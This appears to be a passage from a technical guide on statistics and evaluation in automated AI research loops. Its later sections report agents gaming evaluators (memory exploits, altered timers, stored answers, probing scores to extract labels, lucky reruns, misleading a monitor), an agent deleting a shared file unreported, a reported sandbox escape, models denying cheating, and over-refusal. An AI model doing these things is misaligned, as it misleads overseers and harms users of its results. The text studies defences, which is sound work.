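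Two or three runs are too few to estimate the noise well. After three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. After ten, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate.

The error bar usually reported with a benchmark score accounts for the limited number of test questions, but not for luck in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that retrained the same model with only the random seed changed. Scores varied between training runs about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest.

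Noise also differs between candidates. In Zanolini and Le's training runs, the standard deviation was 0.038 BPB overall and ranged from 0.011 to 0.112 depending on the training recipe. These values are far above the 0.001 in the example, so one setup's noise is a poor guide to another's. Selection also favours noisy candidates, because they produce extreme scores more often. If a loop splits its data at random, the split adds more luck. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of what holds research agents back, warns that inferior solutions can survive because of a favourable seed.

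### Rerun the winner and the baseline

Once the search is over, the loop should run the winner again on seeds it has not used. The original winning run can't count towards the new average, because the loop chose it for its good result.

The baseline needs new runs too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054, and most of the attention went to a single task where it led by 0.300. The lead came from one unusually bad baseline run and disappeared when the runs were repeated. Luck can also make a harmless change look bad. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026), a study of a prompt optimiser, some settings scored far below the baseline on the first seed but came within a few points of it on two others.

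Jain and Linares rerun the few best candidates on ten new seeds, which can change which one they choose. Their second task was to dock while staying outside a forbidden zone. The best single run came from a network with 128 units per layer and scored 0.33, where lower is better. Over ten new seeds, that network averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24. A network with 256 units per layer averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so they chose it instead.

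Their rule accepts a winner only if its new average beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the baseline's noise. On the docking task, the network must also stay safe on every seed. The first task's winner passed easily, missing by 0.101 metres compared with the baseline's 4.04. But the rule would work badly for autoresearch, where useful changes are often about as small as the noise. With ten runs each for the baseline and the changed version, it would reject a real gain of one standard deviation about 99% of the time.

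Their procedure discards a rerun if its training loss is more than twice the original run's, in case busy hardware disrupted it. This rule could also discard real failures and make the winner look better than it is, so anyone using it should apply it to the baseline too.

### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on the size of the gain worth detecting. Let $d$ be that gain divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The number of runs needed for each arm of the comparison, meaning the winner and the baseline, is

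$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ sets how often a useless change may pass, and $z_\beta$ sets how often a real gain should pass. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. Detecting a gain of one standard deviation then takes 13 runs per arm (12.4, rounded up).

If the loop tests 100 useless changes this way, about five will pass. To hold the chance of any false positive to 5% across all 100 tests, each test has to use a false-positive rate of 0.05%. That raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.29 and the number of runs to 35 per arm.

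| True gain, in standard deviations of the noise | Runs per arm, one test | Runs per arm, 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 137 |
| 1 | 13 | 35 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |

The formula treats the noise as known, so the smallest numbers should be a little higher when the noise is estimated from the same runs.

The correction for 100 tests is necessary only if the loop draws a conclusion about each of 100 candidates. If it picks a winner from one run of each candidate and then tests only that winner on new seeds, it makes one test, and 13 runs per arm are enough. At five minutes each, those 26 runs take a little over two hours. Testing all 100 candidates with 35 runs each, against 35 shared baseline runs, would take more than twelve days.

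Running both programs on the same seeds can reduce the required number of runs further. If their scores have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, the number is multiplied by $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.8, three runs per arm would be enough instead of 13. But a change to the network's shape may remove most of that correlation, because the same seed then produces different starting values.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, similarly separates choosing from measuring. A few attempts are enough to pick a good program, provided someone first checks that it follows the rules, but ranking the agent configurations that wrote the programs takes tens of runs.

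### Decide in advance what will count

These calculations assume that the number of runs was fixed beforehand. Suppose a researcher instead applies a standard two-sided 5% test to a useless change after each of ten equal batches of runs, stopping as soon as it passes. The change will pass about 19% of the time. An agent can do this deliberately by rerunning training until it gets a good score, as agents did in a test by Epoch AI.

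Some tests allow continuous checking. *PACE* (2026) presents one for agents that revise themselves. It gives each candidate version a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on every question that only the candidate or only the current version answers correctly. The stake grows by half if the candidate was right and halves if the current version was. If the candidate is no better than the current version, its stake doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop accepts any candidate whose stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a long search can still accept several that are no better.

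Before every run, the agent in Jain and Linares' loop must state its hypothesis, explain how the change should work, compare it with the best result so far, and give a number that would count as failure. The campaign ends when it reaches a limit on time, money or experiments, after three failed or invalid proposals in a row, or when six successful runs in a row fail to beat the earlier best by more than the measured noise. The agent may ask to stop sooner only if it has met the target or has completed at least six experiments covering at least four kinds of change. It can't declare success without reaching the target. Each task had only one campaign, so the results don't show how much these rules helped.

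Hu and Tang's work shows that a plan fixed in advance can catch a misleading early result. In an exploratory study with three seeds, loops that selected on few questions seemed to reduce accuracy on one task, sorting bank customers' queries. The researchers wrote down that hypothesis before testing it with eight new seeds. The apparent harm disappeared, with accuracy changing by −0.6 ± 0.7 points.

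### Remove the changes one at a time

A confirmed winner may still contain useless changes. A removal test, or ablation, undoes one change in the final program and measures the difference. On the docking task, Jain and Linares found that only two of the agent's changes, more demonstrations to learn from and longer training, mattered individually. A program with just those two still beat the baseline by about five standard deviations. The learning rate had also looked important until they remeasured the noise with ten seeds.

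Removing changes one at a time can miss the effect of changes that work together. On the rendezvous task, four changes each seemed to do nothing on their own, but removing all four raised the average miss from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. Part of the reason may be that the test was too coarse. It counted a change as inert if undoing it moved the result by less than 0.13 metres, half the baseline's standard deviation. That threshold is larger than the winner's average miss, so a change could have halved the miss and still counted as inert. The winner's own standard deviation, 0.007 metres, would have been a better basis for the threshold.

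Zanolini and Le measure joint effects by scoring four versions of a program. Suppose that change $c$ alone improves the score by 1, change $d$ alone improves it by 1, and both together improve it by 5. Their interaction is

$$5 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 3$$

If two changes together raise the score by 5 points, and removing either one lowers it by 4, adding up the results of one-at-a-time tests would give a gain of 8 points, which is too high. When two changes do the same job, these tests understate the gain. Removing either one alone doesn't lower the score, so a loop that deletes both for that reason loses the gain.

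An interaction combines the noise of four averages, so measuring it takes about twice as many runs per version as a simple comparison. Some changes can't be removed without breaking later work. On a public leaderboard of computer-checked proofs, Zanolini and Le tried to remove an earlier solver's work from a later proof in 24 cases, and the later proof failed every time.

Even simple removal tests take many runs. Testing 20 kept changes by removing one at a time, with 13 runs of the full program and 13 of each reduced version, requires 273 runs. These would take about 23 hours at five minutes per run, as in autoresearch, but about 20 days at 1.8 hours per run, the time of Karpathy's first nanochat record.

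### Overfitting to the validation data

Even with new seeds, a program that happens to suit the validation data will do well every time if every rerun uses that same data. A loop can end up favouring such programs because it uses each score to decide what to try next.

The risk is small if someone fixes all the candidates before seeing any scores. Suppose that each score is an average error over $n$ validation examples, with the error on each example between 0 and 1. For $k$ candidates, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured error is within

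$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the candidate's true error on unlimited new data. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one candidate, 2.0 for a hundred and 3.0 for a million.

That bound fails when later candidates depend on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. An agent submits 1,000 random answer sheets, reverses every sheet that scores below 50%, and combines all 1,000 by taking the majority answer to each question. After the reversals, a typical sheet scores about 50.4%. Combining the sheets adds up those advantages and gives a score of about 60%, although the combined sheet would still get 50% on new questions. Choosing the best of the 1,000 sheets would have given only 51.6%.

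Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case errors grow as follows:

| How the loop uses the data | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| All $k$ candidates fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ |
| Adaptive candidates, exact scores | $\sqrt{k/n}$ |
| Adaptive candidates, suitable noise added to the scores | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ |

Added noise helps because the loop can no longer read off small quirks of the data.

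### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, put a filter between the researcher and the held-out data. The researcher can use the training data freely but can question the held-out data only through the filter, which follows these steps for each candidate:

1. Compute the candidate's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
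2. Compare the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, return the training score. The researcher learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above it, return the held-out score with random noise added, draw new noise for the threshold, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

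Only candidates that seem to overfit use up the budget, so a careful researcher can ask a very large number of questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, which need only the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01. For each candidate, the Ladder computes the error on the hidden data. If this error is lower than the best published one by more than the step, the Ladder rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new best. Otherwise, it returns the old best. For instance, if the published best is 0.24, a candidate with an error of 0.235 gets back 0.24, and one with an error of 0.226 gets back 0.23.

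The Ladder limits what a competitor can learn, because most submissions return nothing new and the published error can fall only a limited number of times. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, its worst-case error grows as $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so even a huge number of adaptive submissions adds limited error. The guarantee covers only the best published score, not every candidate's, but that is enough for a keep-or-discard rule.

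Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, told a research agent only whether each candidate had beaten the best so far, so all it learned about the validation data was a sequence of yes-or-no answers. The first candidate always counts as an improvement, so after $T$ candidates at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ different sequences can lead to the $j$-th improvement. Substituting this number for $k$ in the bound for fixed candidates gives a guarantee for an adaptive search. With 50 candidates, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

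### How severe the problem is in practice

Worst-case bounds describe an agent that tries to extract as much as possible from the validation data. Ordinary research seems to overfit far less. Bertran and colleagues recount that in 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose original test sets researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

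Research agents have behaved similarly when the validation set was large. Bertran and colleagues ran Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. Validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. Agents that received only the one-bit answers did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. On the five tasks where the bound applied, the gap between validation and held-out accuracy never exceeded 1.9 points.

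The researchers suggest that good training strategies are simple enough to carry little information about the validation data. To test this, they summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means.

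The difference from the 13 to 20 points in Hu and Tang's loops is mostly due to the number of test questions. An accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 11 points when measured on 16 questions and 0.6 points when measured on 5,000.

Even when a loop tests changes on thousands of examples, many of the improvements it accepts can be false. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran loops in which Qwen2.5-7B improved a program that classifies forest cover. Each loop ran 200 rounds of up to eight proposals, all judged on the same 2,000 examples. In 30 loops that always kept the best-scoring improvement, 75 of about 390 accepted changes (19%) failed to improve accuracy on 50,000 held-out examples. With 10,000 examples for selection, 17% still failed. The researchers counted any measured improvement of zero or less as false, so some of these changes were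 probably tiny real gains that the held-out data missed by chance.

Their remedy, REUSE, tells the proposing model only which change it accepted, if any. It then divides a total error allowance $\alpha$ among all the histories that such decisions could produce. With $K$ candidates per round, $p$ acceptances in the first $t-1$ rounds could have happened in $N = \binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways. Each of the $K$ comparisons in round $t$ then gets

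$$\frac{\alpha}{K N}\; w_t\, v_p$$

where the weights $w_t$ and $v_p$ shrink as rounds and acceptances accumulate. The test is therefore fairly lenient at first and becomes very strict. REUSE accepted no false changes in any of the 30 loops.

### Confirm or keep exploring

Every confirming run uses time that could have gone to a new idea. Hu and Tang's model allows a rough comparison. If a loop tests $m$ candidates with $r$ runs each and selects the best average, and the average candidate is neutral, the expected true gain is

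$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/r}}\;\kappa_m$$

where $s$ is again the spread of the true gains, $\sigma$ is the noise of one run, and $\kappa_m$ is the expected highest value among $m$ draws from a standard bell curve. The table gives the result for 100 runs and a noise of 0.001 BPB.

| Spread of true gains | 100 candidates, 1 run each | 25 candidates, 4 runs each | 10 candidates, 10 runs each |
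|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0071 | 0.0058 | 0.0046 |
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Trying more ideas is best when they differ by much more than the noise. Repeating runs becomes worthwhile when the differences are smaller, as they tend to be late in a search. In the middle row, the loop loses almost nothing by running each candidate four times. With single runs, it would report a gain of 0.0035, twice the true figure.

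In experiments, strict rules for accepting changes during the search have often led to smaller gains than looser rules. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection questions, a rule that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points behind the simple keep-if-better rule. A conventional significance test ended 7 points behind with one model and 12 with another on the question-sorting task. Accepting false changes also did little lasting harm in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where the loops that did so improved true accuracy by 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. A test corrected for all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false changes, but with 2,000 examples it accepted so few real improvements that accuracy rose by only 2.35 points.

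A larger evaluation set is a more promising use of the same effort, but it leaves less of the budget for search. Going from 16 to 256 questions raised the true gain on question sorting from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of Hu and Tang's two models. The larger set brought no clear benefit for GEPA, the prompt optimiser, because the same budget allowed about ten times as much search with the small set.

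A loop can therefore use a lenient test while it searches, as long as someone checks the result before relying on it. False gains do more harm when they are used outside the search, for example when an agent records them as lessons for later campaigns or a company pays to try them on a much larger model. Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, added such a check to an agent loop that looks for better ways to combine economic forecasts. Shin evaluated the methods on held-out data only after the search had ended.

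Hu and Tang checked the reported gain by scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search itself. It removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take several hundred questions.

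## When the score rises but the result is no better

Repeated runs protect a loop against luck, but some gains survive any number of repeats and are still worthless. They improve $f(c)$, the candidate's true score under the evaluator, but people usually want something else, such as a program that is fast in daily use or a chatbot that doesn't lie. If $g(c)$ measures that, then

$$f(c) = g(c) + h(c)$$

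where $h(c)$ is the part of the score that doesn't reflect what people want. A candidate can raise $h(c)$ by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also rely on a peculiarity of the model or data in the search, and then the gain doesn't transfer.

An exploit can also ruin the rest of the search. Suppose legitimate edits make a program up to 5% faster, and one candidate exploits the timer so that it appears to run 18 times as fast. Once the loop keeps that candidate, later ones inherit the exploit, and a version without it can no longer score high enough to replace them.

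### Fast programs that skip the work

The simplest cases come from loops that write kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a loop that evolved kernels with the help of language models. CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its processors. The company reported that some of the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

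Some of these kernels were bogus. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined several and found that the loop had bypassed the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can pass such a check by doing nothing. The evaluator runs a reference program, which leaves the correct answer in the processor's memory. It then runs the candidate, giving it the same memory for its own answer. If the candidate writes nothing there, the check finds the reference program's answer and passes the candidate, which also runs extremely fast because it does no work.

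Sakana AI later presented a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It tests kernels under more varied conditions and uses language models to filter out incorrect ones. Other projects have had the same problem. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained to write fast kernels achieved an 18-fold speed-up that was entirely artificial. A graphics processor can work through several queues of tasks at once, and the model had put its work in a queue that the timer didn't measure. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported speed-ups of 100 to 228 times with kernels that calculated an answer once and then returned the stored copy.

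*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, has the best count of these tricks. Its checks rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Four exploits account for most of the rejections.

| Exploit | How it raises the score | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | The kernel calculates with less precise numbers than the task requires, then converts the answer | 6.4% |
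| Altered timer | The program replaces the timing function with one that reports a shorter time | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | The kernel runs in a queue that the timer doesn't record | 2.5% |
| Stored answers | The kernel saves its answers during the correctness check and replays them during the timing | 1.6% |

The most common exploit, lowering precision to gain speed, is also the mildest. Engineers often make this trade, and it counts as cheating here only because the task required full precision. A loop can detect the violation only if someone has written that requirement into the evaluator.

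Speed is easier to check than most scores because it has a physical limit. An H100 processor can move about 3.35 terabytes a second to or from its main memory, so a kernel that has to read one gigabyte and write another needs at least 0.6 milliseconds. If the evaluator reports 0.02 milliseconds, the result is false, however it was produced. This check only catches speeds above the limit, so it would miss a false gain of 20% on a kernel that runs at half the possible speed.

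### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Exploits and failed transfer both appeared in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. The study examined weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers want to know how the strong model can learn what the labels are meant to teach without also learning the weak model's mistakes.

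Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), used pairs of chat responses, and the models had to say which response in each pair was better. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small and fairly old open model. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had eight times as many parameters and had to learn from the teacher's labels without seeing any correct ones. The score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

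$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Each $A$ is an accuracy on test pairs, and $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one at 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), read and posted findings on a shared forum, and sent its predictions to a remote server that returned the PGR. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

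In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and finished at almost three times the human score, but well short of 0.97.

The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat because the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test pairs served as validation data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The human baseline of 0.23 is also weak, since it comes from a week of tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Even so, the gap is far too large for lucky seeds to explain.

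### What the agents exploited

The agents also worked on two other tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents wrote tests, ran the code and read off the result. They also worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right.

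All these tricks produce correct labels, so an evaluator that measures only accuracy would rate them highly. But they are useless for the research goal of learning from a weak teacher when nobody can run the code or look up the answer.

Other exploits used the scoring server. Suppose the test has 1,000 pairs. An agent submits its predictions, changes one of them and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. About a thousand submissions would reveal every label. The agents extracted only the labels of the five pairs they were least sure about. The Ladder, the leaderboard rule described earlier, would hide most score differences this small. Agents also trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next.

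Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to exploit, but none of them predicted these tricks. When they patched one hole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours of search. The researchers therefore used the chat task, which had proved the hardest to exploit, for the main search. They disqualified the exploits they detected.

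### The winning ideas outside the search

The researchers then applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the best human result there. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

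The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses people find helpful. The best configuration raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement says that this test used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But the method identified in the research post had a PGR of 0.78 in the search, which was not the top score. For each training pair, the method uses the teacher's confidence and the student's own preference to estimate how likely the teacher's label is to be wrong. It combines the two into a corrected label, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats the estimate with the improved student.

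On the production data, the student's own preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues measured those preferences only by how strongly the model favoured the letter A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. The result is a real failure to transfer, but it comes from one attempt with one idea and doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have done better.

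### Ten alignment failures

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each candidate was a training program that ran for about 30 minutes on one H200 graphics processor and changed a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

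Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. If a benchmark's best possible score is 1, a candidate that raises the score from $b_0$ to $b_1$ closes a fraction

$$q = \frac{b_1 - b_0}{1 - b_0}$$

of the gap. The loop maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the $n$-th root of the product of all $n$. A candidate that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5. One that closes 90% on two of them and nothing on the third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6. An exploit that works on a single benchmark is therefore worth nothing.

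The agents never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator returned only overall scores. Before training, they had to describe each method in a short paper, which the harness then froze. A second copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from the agent or a larger model.

For each behaviour, the researchers hid one additional benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it in two more ways. The first test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour and a judge scores the worst response. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every behaviour, in conversations of one,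 three and five turns. In the second test, the researchers applied the same methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and these models also improved.

The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

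Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided. The people wrote down an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The geometric mean also puts first drafts at a severe disadvantage, because an idea scores zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero.

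In a fairer test of human ideas, the researchers compared 30 searches in which the agents were given a human idea to start from with 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

After the searches, a monitor built from language models read every transcript, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had run the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had written training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code (some cases involved more than one offence). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

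### Why transfer differed

The August methods held up in new settings much better than the April method did on Sonnet 4. The number of benchmarks used in the search probably explains a good part of this difference. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested its effect directly. They first ran one team of agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another. They then ran three teams on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), each with a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. The main April search also improved one score on one kind of data.

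The methods also differ in what they need from a model. The April method needed the student to have clear preferences of its own, which it lacked on the production data. In August, 74% of the methods built training examples from the outputs of the model they were training. When the researchers moved such a method to a larger model, it could produce new examples suited to that model. This may have helped, but nobody has tested it separately.

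The August study also used an easier test. It measured whether a trained model behaved better than an untrained one, and only on open models up to 4.7 times as large. The April test required the method to transfer from a model with 4 billion parameters to a commercial one and improve the result of a production training system. The August methods might have failed that test as well.

The August paper does include a trial on a stronger model, but the improvements did not have to transfer from another model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and tested every candidate directly on that model. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the 72% of the released Opus 4.8. But the search selected that attempt for its Petri score, so the 65%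 is a validation result.

*Auto-Research Arena* found the same problem in ordinary training code, where six programs tuned for ten-minute runs all fell behind the reference program after an hour. A search adapts its candidates to whatever it holds constant, such as the dataset, the model or the length of training. It is safest to vary those conditions during the search or, if feasible, to search in the setting where the result will be used.

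### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable cheating rates for current models. The reward-hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal, and InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Agents Cheat Far Less Than Competitors* (2026).

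| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are informative, but the small ones may not be. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4.0%, so a single scenario could explain the gap between Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra.

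The tasks were not research loops, and a loop gives a model many more chances to cheat. If each experiment independently had a 0.8% chance of involving a cheat, a search of 100 experiments would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. At 4.1% per experiment, that chance would rise to 98%. The loop then picks the candidate with the highest score, and a successful cheat is likely to score highest.

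How often a model cheats also depends on what it has seen other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. When given new problems, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

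Recording every failure, as is often advised, is risky when agents share a log, because other agents can copy a rejected exploit from it. A loop with several agents should probably record in the shared log only that an attempt broke the rules, and keep the details where only people and monitors can read them.

### Putting the evaluator out of reach

The obvious defence is to run the evaluator where the agent can't change it. In the August study, the held-out data belonged to a separate user account, and the agents' account had no permission to read it. A setup like this prevents an agent from editing the scoring code or opening the answer file, which a written instruction alone does not.

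Kernels need more separation from the evaluator, because the evaluator has to run them. If both run in the same program, a candidate kernel can replace the timing function during the test. The evaluator should therefore start the candidate as a separate program and time it from outside.

Isolation doesn't help when information leaks through the scores. The April server was remote and held all the labels, yet the agents worked out some of them from the scores they received for ordinary submissions. Agents can also break out of isolation. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

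### Extra tests and fresh data

A second defence is to require every candidate to pass other tests as well as improve the score. For kernels, this means checking the output. For a chatbot, it can mean checking that the model still answers harmless questions, because a model can score well on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. In the August study, one team worked only on HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks. Its methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. Without the check, the loop would have chosen a model that refuses too much.

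Such tests don't prevent losses too small for them to detect. The main August search required each model to keep its general ability, which it checked with several hundred questions on knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. With so few questions, a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before a model failed. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be chance. If a search can raise its main score by weakening another ability, it will tend to weaken that ability as much as the test allows.

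Testing on fresh data catches different exploits. A kernel that returns stored answers fails when the inputs change between runs, and a model that has memorised test questions fails on new ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this idea to measure the problem. It has agents improve a score that takes little compute to calculate, then evaluates their code on realistic tasks that they can't see.

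But fresh data may contain the same shortcut as the old data. Wen and colleagues also tested on harder programming problems and on harder mathematics problems from a different competition, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. The most common answer to a competition problem is usually correct in any year, so new problems don't expose an agent that relies on this. Only data without the pattern would expose it, and someone has to suspect the pattern before they can look for such data.

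### Reading the transcripts

A person or a language model can also read the record of what the agent did to catch tricks that the score doesn't reveal, such as rerunning a model until it scores well by chance. One agent in the August study wrote in its reasoning that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which showed that it knew the reruns weren't improving the model.

Monitors miss some cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which used a language model to search transcripts for cheating, calls its rates lower-bound estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found, but warns that the tool may have overlooked others. Reviewing only the flagged cases removes false alarms but doesn't find missed ones. The 2.4% in the August study likewise counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen, Wen and Kirchner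 add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in UK AISI's test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it afterwards.

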